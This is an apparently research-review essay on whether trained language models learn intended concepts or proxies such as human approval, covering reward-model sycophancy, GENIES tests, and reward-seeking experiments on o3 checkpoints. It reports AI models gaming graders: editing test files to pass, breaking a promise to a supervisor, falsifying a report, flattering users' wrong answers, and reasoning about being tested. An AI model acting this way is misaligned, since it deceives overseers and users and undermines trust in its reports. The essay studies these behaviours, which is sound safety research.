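A network needs hardly any pretraining to detect a simple proxy, such as the word "the" or a patch of water, so more pretraining mostly helps it learn the intended concept. When the proxy is human approval, more pretraining also helps it learn the proxy, because a model needs to know a lot about people to predict what they will approve.

The linear model from the previous section shows why this matters. If intent has strength $s_i$ and its rival has strength $s_r$, and the two agree on every training example, intent supplies this share of the score:

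$$\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + s_r^2}$$

Suppose more pretraining makes intent eight times as strong:

| Rival | Pretraining | Strength of intent | Strength of rival | Intent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular word | Little | 0.5 | 2 | 6% |
| A particular word | Much | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| Approval | Little | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Approval | Much | 4 | 8 | 20% |

When intent competes with a word, it goes from having almost no influence to determining nearly all of the outcome, but it gains nothing over a concept that grows as fast as it does. If approval grew only to strength 3, intent would supply 64% of the score. The outcome therefore depends on which concept pretraining strengthens faster, and none of the experiments above measured that. The exception in Mikula and colleagues' results is a small warning, because models learn to recognise people's names in pretraining, and the model with more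 pretraining seemed to rely on that skill more. A sycophancy direction appears early in pretraining, but that doesn't settle the question either, because RoBERTa represented grammar long before it tended to generalise by it.

Chiang's argument may even imply that more pretraining favours the proxy when the proxy is approval. The argument is that a model can avoid relying on a suspicious word because the rest of the text determines the correct label. But a summariser's labels are the raters' marks, and if a model has learned to predict ratings from text, its best guess at a mark is close to being the proxy itself.

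Approval is also harder to separate from good work than a background is from a bird. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter only in combination with others. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so developers can train a model to ignore it. The word "not" doesn't determine a sentence's meaning on its own, but a model that ignored it would misread many sentences. Much of what raters approve of also depends on context. A clear recommendation is valuable when the report supports one and misleading when it doesn't, so the boiler summariser shouldn't learn to ignore recommendations.

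More pretraining probably makes the crudest proxies less likely. A summariser with a good grasp of reports should be less likely to rely on whether a headline figure is present, so the choice may then be mostly between abstract concepts such as faithfulness and approval. That would be progress, but it could also make failures harder to notice, because a crude proxy, such as always adding a headline figure, will sometimes produce obvious nonsense.

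The ability to learn from a few counterexamples could also favour either the intended concept or the proxy. In Tu and colleagues' data, fewer than one example in 500 was enough to weaken a shortcut, because those examples had correct labels. If raters consistently reward a certain kind of misleading summary in one case in 500, a well-pretrained model may generalise from those ratings just as efficiently. Tülu 3 learned its mistaken rule about inventions from about one example in 4,000.

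## Which concept do reward models learn from human ratings?

Reward models allow a fairly direct test of whether pretrained models learn to recognize good work or work that people approve of, because each one is a pretrained language model that has learned from people's choices between answers. These two concepts are harder to separate than a bird and its background, which researchers can separate by editing the photograph.

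### The training objective

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer, which scores every possible next token, and replace it with a layer that has a single output. If $h(x,y)$ is the activation after the model has read prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the reward is $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$. Training treats the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ as

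$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the loss Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to that prompt.

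The objective also determines which concepts enter the reward first. If $w$ starts near zero, the first step of gradient descent moves it towards the average of $h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_0)$. This is the difference in means between preferred and rejected answers, similar to the directions researchers use for steering. Anything that preferred answers have more of on average will raise the reward, and will raise it more if the pretrained model represents it strongly.

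### What raters reward

People show some preference for answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in new comparisons, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

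No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Raters therefore rewarded both concepts, and a reward model that learned their choices well would combine the two.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They generated several answers and kept the one it scored highest. The answers chosen this way were less truthful than those chosen when they first gave the preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The preference model could evidently detect truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested. Training on human choices had left the intended concept in place but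 with too little influence on those scores.

A preference for agreement isn't a flaw when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took this into account when they reexamined three preference datasets. For each, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Many of the larger gaps came from cases where the user's claim was valid.

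But the datasets differed when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, with a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Learning the concept "what this person wants to hear" would therefore help a reward model predict these ratings in Chatbot Arena but not in Community Alignment. The difference may come from the instructions and the conversations as well as from the raters.

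*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checks on agreement between them won't catch. Replacing people with a language model doesn't guarantee better ratings. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to these comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

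### Instruction-following and its lookalikes

A reward model could learn the wrong concept even when every rating is correct. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested for this by fine-tuning LLaMA-30B to choose which of two answers follows an instruction better, then testing it on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 such pairs of training and test data, which they call distribution shifts, in eight categories.

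Six of the categories vary things such as the subject, difficulty or language, and reward models often did well on these. For example, a model trained only on Python problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. A good answer to an ordinary instruction follows the instruction, but it is also accurate, helpful and similar to what a competent person might post online. A model that had learned to judge any one of these properties could transfer from Python to history, so this result doesn't show which one it learned.

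The remaining two categories contain conflict examples. One prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. An instruction-follower would answer in lower case, while a character who likes money might not. Other prompts ask for a wrong answer, so an accurate answer disobeys the instruction. Clymer and colleagues also included questions that people tend to get wrong, to see whether the reward model would score the common mistake above the correct answer.

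The table gives some of the results, where chance accuracy is 50%. The last column shows LLaMA-30B's best accuracy after training on the test task itself or a cleaned version of it.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Best accuracy with training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | The instruction calls for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | A reasoning question has a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
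| Python | The instruction calls for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | The prompt offers a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | The user names the wrong poet | 94% | 97% |

Training on a few hundred examples of each task was enough to raise the low scores, so they were not mainly due to a lack of ability. Clymer and colleagues caution that this training could also have taught the model new skills, and that high accuracy doesn't prove it has an abstract concept of instruction-following.

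To find out what the reward models had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a baseline that always chose the answer to which the pretrained model assigned the higher probability per token. The main reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%. It was therefore better at predicting which answer looked more like pretraining text than at the task it was trained for. The researchers concluded that reward models favour personas that resemble internet text, including the personas' mistakes and susceptibility to bribes.

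This preference can't come directly from the layer that produces the reward, because that layer starts with random weights. Reversing the labels would reverse the preferences. The models may have learned to prefer probable text because it was a useful cue in training. The baseline chose correctly in 78% of training examples for the six ordinary categories and 67% for the other two. If so, the models' mistakes should have resembled the baseline's most closely where the baseline worked best in training, but the correlation was only 0.2.

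The researchers also suggested that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model. They had only weak evidence for this, but it fits the distinction between availability and predictivity. Pretraining may make "what an agreeable, knowledgeable person would write" easier to use than "what this instruction requires", although the model can learn to apply both. Larger models did better on the six ordinary categories but no better on average on the conflict examples, and their mistakes matched the baseline's more often. This counts against the hopeful view, but the models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

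Conflict examples in training helped more in some cases than in others. Adding 6 to a training set of 650 changed how a model treated misattributed poems. But a model trained on mostly short preferred answers kept preferring short answers even when 10% of the preferred answers were long. Its training loss was close to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

### Reading the concept from the activations

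If a pretrained model already represents instruction-following, developers might get better results by finding that representation than by fine-tuning the whole network. Clymer and colleagues compared several ways of finding it on the 15 hardest shifts. The most successful was mass mean shift, which takes the difference between the mean activations for good and bad answers in the 48 attention heads that best separate the two in training. They then used the resulting direction to choose between new answers.

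The researchers scored each method by its improvement over the probable-text baseline, as a share of the best accuracy LLaMA-30B could reach with training on the task. A method that reached this best accuracy on every shift would have scored about 48%:

| Method | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12% |
| Two other methods that average activations | 9% each |
| A search for a truth direction without labels | 4% |
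| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than mass mean shift on data like the training set (94% compared with 86%) but generalised less well. The methods that read activations were therefore less accurate on familiar examples but did better when the intended and proxy concepts conflicted. Mass mean shift was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

Mass mean shift's average also overstates how well it found the right concept. Nearly two thirds of its lead over fine-tuning comes from one shift, from short to long answers. It improved on the baseline by 63% on that shift, but the baseline did so badly that guessing at random improved on it by 52%. The results for misattributed poems are more encouraging, since mass mean shift gained 23% and a related method gained 41%, while fine-tuning did worse than the baseline. But no method was best on every shift, so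 developers would still have needed conflict examples to know which one to trust.

### Sycophancy in newer reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but the problem remains. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including Skywork-Llama-8B, then the leader on a standard benchmark. For each model, they kept only multiple-choice questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest reward when the user offered no opinion. They then added a line in which the user suggested an answer, and recorded how often the suggested answer won:

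| Reward model | Chooses the user's answer when it is wrong | Chooses the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The filter rules out ignorance as an explanation, as it does in the experiments on sycophancy in chat models. Even the best reward model gave the higher score to the user's mistake in almost a quarter of cases. A language model trained on such rewards would sometimes get a higher reward for abandoning a correct answer.

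Other biases were easier to remove. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long. Fein and colleagues computed a length direction as a difference in means and removed it from the final activations. Accuracy on long answers rose to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. The same method worked for the bias toward confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers had reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models, and the correction removed almost all of this penalty.

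The method didn't work reliably for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't, then removed it. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B then followed wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on the questions it had got wrong without a suggestion, it also followed correct suggestions only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, the rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while the rate of following correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

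Fein and colleagues conclude that the bias is collinear with useful parts of the reward signal, meaning that the direction that makes a reward model favour a user's mistake also helps it identify good answers. As further evidence, they used a linear classifier on each model's final layer to try to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, so the two were hard or impossible to separate linearly.

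### Why chat models look different

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic from genuine agreement inside chat models with an AUC above 0.97. This result may be compatible with that of Fein and colleagues, because the separation was in the middle layers and the two directions partly realigned in later layers. Fein and colleagues looked only at the final layer, just before the model produces its reward. If truth and agreement both raise the reward, the last layers can add them together without representing each separately. Probing a reward model's middle layers would test this explanation.

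The training objective may also contribute, because it compares answers only within a prompt. A reward model can therefore score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another. Agreement with a right suggestion and agreement with a wrong one always occur in answers to different prompts, so differences between prompts could prevent a classifier from detecting the difference in truth, even if the model can still rank the answers to each prompt.

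The two studies also changed different things. Suppose $A$ is +1 for an answer that matches the user's suggestion and −1 otherwise, $T$ is +1 for an answer the reward model considers true and −1 otherwise, and the reward is

$$r = aA + tT$$

with $a$ and $t$ both positive. If the user suggests a false answer, it earns $a - t$ and the true answer earns $t - a$, so the model prefers the false one whenever $a > t$. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along a direction that distinguished sycophantic agreement from everything else, which can include truth as well as agreement. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement in general, which corresponds to setting $a$ to zero.

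Setting $a$ to zero would stop a reward model from following wrong suggestions, but it would also stop right suggestions from correcting the model's own mistakes. Some helpful agreement would therefore be lost even if the model represented agreement and truth separately. The remaining influence of wrong suggestions is better evidence that the bias is entangled with other signals. Skywork-Llama-8B still followed them on 46.9% of the mathematics questions, down from 51.0%. If agreement had been a single removable term, the rate should have fallen to nearly zero.

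*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier study of a 7-billion-parameter preference model, also found that several features contributed to the same preference. The model gave higher rewards to responses that admitted a mistake and told the user they were right, even about simple facts such as the capital of France. Removing three features together lowered the reward, but not by enough to explain the whole effect. The paper suggests that most such features come from pretraining and that preference training mainly changes how the model combines them, but describes this as an unsubstantiated hypothesis.

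### What the base model contributes

Training different base models on identical ratings tests the influence of pretraining more directly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after studying ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

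The wider study used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference was relative, since the ten answers that Llama-based models scored highest contained more communion words than agency words on average.

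The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before instruction tuning or any training as reward models. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right. If reward training could turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, then for a given prompt $x$ the reward would have to be proportional, up to a constant, to

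$$\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

They weighted this by how likely the models were to produce each token, so that very rare tokens didn't dominate. In all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned versions, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never disappeared. Other runs needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference, and even that many did not eliminate it between Qwen-based reward models and those based on Llama or Gemma. Two outside models retained a large difference after more than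 630,000 comparisons, though their training included a term that preserved the base model's ability to generate text.

This is good evidence that pretraining influences which concept a reward model uses when the ratings fit more than one. It doesn't show that pretraining favours intent over approval, because the question about the greatest thing ever has no intended answer. A base model might pass on a strong concept of faithfulness in the same way, but it might also pass on a strong concept of pleasing people. Training on more ratings weakens the base model's influence, and whether this helps depends on whether the raters are better judges than the base model.

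### From a flawed reward to persuasive answers

A language model trained on a reward model may acquire its biases. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\gamma r}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a share $p$ of the original model's answers agree with a user's false claim, that share initially changes at the rate

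$$p(1-p)\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where the bars denote the average reward for answers that agree and answers that correct the user. This is the covariance between agreement and reward, and it is the basis of the result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If 20% of the answers agree and they earn half a point more than the others, the share rises to about 29% at $\gamma = 1$. The average matters here, not the number of comparisons each kind of answer wins. A reward model could prefer the correction in most comparisons and still increase sycophancy, if a few flattering answers earn very high rewards.

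Training could also make wrong answers more convincing, as in the study by Wen and colleagues in which evaluators' approval rose while correctness hardly changed. That study covered two versions of a question-answering task and one programming task, where the reward came from passing the two easiest tests instead of from a learned reward model. To measure how misleading the answers were, the researchers looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted how often evaluators accepted the wrong answer:

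| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative and argued for its wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

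These figures no longer reliably estimate how often standard training with human feedback produces convincing wrong answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and experiments and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their correction doesn't cover the other experiments, and the evaluators' mistakes may still show how convincing wrong answers can become under a badly flawed reward.

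## Does reinforcement learning make models follow the grader?

A language model trained on a flawed reward may learn specific habits that the flaws encourage, such as agreeing too readily or writing code that passes only the easiest tests. It may also learn a more general strategy, called reward-seeking, of working out what the grader rewards and then providing it. Højmark and colleagues use the term broadly, so the grader can be a reward model in training, a test before release or a monitor during use. Unlike a fixed habit, reward-seeking behaviour changes when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

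Where the grader rewards what developers intend, a reward-seeking model and an intent-following model earn the same reward, so developers can't easily tell them apart by their scores. Where the grader rewards something else, training favours the reward-seeking model. The intent-following model can score higher only if the reward-seeking model mispredicts what the grader rewards, and further training tends to correct such errors.

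A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is following the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least some transcripts therefore contained such actions without any reasoning about the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

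Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as blog posts, company memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers a certain style of Python code. They then fine-tuned the model under study to predict these documents, as in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might simply imitate the AI.

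The researchers chose three questions of programming style that have no correct answer. A programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension, and catch errors or let the program stop.

Højmark and colleagues tried a simpler version of the experiment, in which the documents described only one party's preference, on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It did not work because the models adopted the style in the documents to roughly the same extent whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about an invented EU regulation requiring list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote list comprehensions.

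The researchers call this belief transfer. It could make a model that wants to serve users look like a reward-seeker, because the model may reasonably treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users like.

The experiment sets the grader's preferences against users' preferences. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and another trains on documents with these preferences reversed. The grader and users each get about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, so neither has an advantage in volume. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use more double quotes than the second. If it follows users, the first copy will use fewer. If it follows neither, both copies will write much the same code.

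Take a feature such as double quotes. Let $p_G$ be the share of answers with this feature in the copy where the grader prefers it, and $p_D$ the share in the copy where the opposing party prefers it. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by the difference between the two in log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader. The formula uses log-odds because percentages can't fall much when they are near 0 or rise much when they are near 100. A model that already uses double quotes 95% of the time can increase this by only 5 percentage points, however closely it follows the grader. On the log-odds scale, a difference of a given size always means the odds have changed by the same factor.

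### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also used the method to test whether a model keeps a promise, a more important choice than quotation marks. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and admit that it can't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. The documents for one copy describe a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty. The documents for the other copy swap these preferences.

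The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint from the part of o3's reinforcement learning that trained its capabilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
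| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about 6.7 to 1 at 87% and about 1 to 10 at 9%. The log odds are 1.90 and −2.31, a gap of about 4.2, so the odds were about 68 times as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion. For the early checkpoint, the log odds are −0.41 and −1.15, so the odds were only about twice as high.

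The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it trained on the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, and nearly all the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition, the documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed, so the model became honest despite what it had learned about its developers' wishes. A model that is honest for this reason may stay honest only as long as it expects the grader to reward honesty.

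The documents described situations much like the test, which made it easy to apply what they taught. But beliefs about the grader had a similar effect on the same copies in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The effect was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Models with a known target

To check that the method identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they prompted the original model to act for the chosen party and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the party appeared to be the model's own goal, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

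On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. When the grader-trained model had to choose between the grader and users, its use of list comprehensions shifted by 81 points towards the grader's preference. The grader-trained and leadership-trained models also gave the expected results on three longer coding tests.

The user-trained model, however, slightly favoured the grader over users on all three of those tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, the user-trained model had learned its target least well, and more varied training data had shrunk the grader's advantage during development. Training the model to please users also moved the measurement towards users on all four tests, as it should have.

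This is a reasonable defence, but the failure affects how to read the other results. A positive gap doesn't prove that a model follows the grader above all, since even a model trained to please users can have one. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence. For example, if the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, this could raise every measurement by a similar amount, but that alone wouldn't make the gap grow from one checkpoint to the next.

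### What changed over the o3 run

The main evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from four o3 checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each, covering all three matters of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They included the law because a coding model had little reason to care about it. They then examined the style of the code the copies wrote in 14 kinds of task.

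The grader's advantage over each of the other three parties, averaged over the tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps among the other three changed much less. If the model had simply become more responsive to anything it learned from documents, those gaps should have grown too.

The rise was strong on short Python problems and on the promise test. But on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers calculated only a 17% probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown.

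The models recalled the documents inconsistently, which makes the trend harder to interpret. When the researchers asked directly, every checkpoint could report the grader's preference almost perfectly. But while writing code, the models often didn't mention what they had learned, and when they did, they almost always mentioned the grader. In ten of the tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the grader in about 11% of the samples with the longest reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. Training could therefore have widened the gap by making the model better at remembering the documents, without changing which party it would follow if it remembered both.

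Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the samples in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference. The grader's advantage still grew on average, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of those ten tasks, so the check is fairly weak.

They also found that recall can depend on what a model is trying to do. When the documents set the EU law against the leadership, their leadership-trained model correctly reported the law's preference only 27% of the time. After training on the documents about the law alone, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the one it thought the leadership would like. Forgetting what users want may therefore be part of how a grader-following model behaves, though it might be easier to fix with a reminder.

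Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the measurement, which states the grader's and the other party's preferences in the prompt, but it showed a different trend. The o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader, but the shift didn't grow over training, and in many comparisons it shrank. The researchers think this method fails because a capable model may recognise the stated conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

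Their explanation is plausible, and they did find more reasoning about tests and oversight in the late checkpoint. But they distrust the prompts partly because the prompts didn't show the rise in reward-seeking they expected. The case for a trend would be stronger if a third method, such as measuring grader awareness in the activations and steering against it, also showed one on these checkpoints.

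### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a further test. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the reward depended only on unit tests, and both had learned to change the test files instead of solving the task. Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained these models, so testing them was also an independent check on the method.

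In response to documents describing the grader's taste in code, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its use of list comprehensions on short Python problems by an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 points for the original model. If the cheating version had learned only a narrow trick and nothing about graders in general, it should have responded much as the original did, because the documents never mentioned the trick. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more.

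The jump from 33 to 86 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a general tendency to satisfy the grader. However, the training was an extreme case because it consistently rewarded cheating, and the figures cover one matter of style on short tasks. On the promise test, the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 showed no clear shift towards the grader, partly because both versions almost never caught errors in the way one of the measures required.

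All these experiments involve coding, and most of the tasks are short. Højmark and colleagues chose coding because developers train models heavily on it and because its graders are easy to guess at, so they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model. They also needed many attempts to find documents and settings that gave reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that it isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the documents.

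### Reasoning about the test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) also studied this run. In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model asked to fix a program might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

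On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% over this part of training. OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tasks at this stage. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't making this claim indiscriminately. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The incentives in the scenario mattered, however. In one test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, its reasoning about the evaluation increased sharply over training. There was no such increase in an otherwise similar version where a low score would block deployment.

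OpenAI then compared the last checkpoint from this part of training with the version of o3 it released after safety training. The share of samples with metagaming changed very differently in three tests:

| Test | Before safety training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that nobody could complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz in which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| A log whose true readings would bring a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |

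Misaligned actions also rose in the quiz, from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples, but fell in the log test, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the log test rate fell because the model now reports the true readings for the right reasons or because it has only stopped writing about its grader. The model may also have learned that graders reward honesty in tests like this one.

Running the promise experiment on the released o3 would be a good way to test whether safety training did more than update the model's beliefs about the grader. If the model kept its promise even after learning that the grader rewards completion, safety training would have done more. Højmark and colleagues tested only checkpoints without safety training, so we can't infer from the 87% and the 9% how the released model would behave.

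Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's monitoring, confirmed by manual review, found it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates cover only metagaming that appears in the models' text, but they fit the view that a model may reason at length about graders in tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in everyday requests, such as for a recipe.

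### What the transcripts can show

What counts as outside a scenario is often unclear. A language model receives only text, and understanding that text requires considering who wrote it and what they want. If a user asks for a function that sorts dates, thinking about how the user will check it is part of doing the job well. A careful programmer also considers which cases the tests will cover. A model might therefore write the same sentence about hidden tests whether it is trying to cheat or trying to write code that works.

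In one of OpenAI's own examples, the model had to say whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it answered incorrectly after long and tangled reasoning. Answering this question requires thinking about where the text came from and why someone might have written it. Since the question was about oversight, the fact that the model thought about oversight is little evidence of what it learned from reinforcement learning.

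OpenAI doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself, and it agrees that transcripts like this one don't clearly show why the model answered as it did. When tested on its interest in power, the model reasoned more and more about what the test would reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI also looked for signs that the model had adopted a generally malicious character and found none.

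Højmark and colleagues add that metagaming and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. For example, a model may think about its grader and still do what the user wants. So changing the model's belief and measuring the effect on its behaviour, as they did, is more informative than counting suspicious sentences. The rise in metagaming is better evidence that the model had become more inclined to think about graders than that it had become more inclined to follow them. Thinking about graders more often would make it easier for training to strengthen any tendency to follow them.

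### Must reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a model trained with reward will come to want reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to the answer and $R(y)$ is the reward. The reward is only a multiplier. It determines how much the update strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, and the model never has to represent it. If a model wrote a faithful summary because it was trying to be faithful, a high reward will strengthen that.

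Højmark and colleagues accept this point and build it into their definition of reward-seeking. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent earned a high reward, but they don't count it as reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader.

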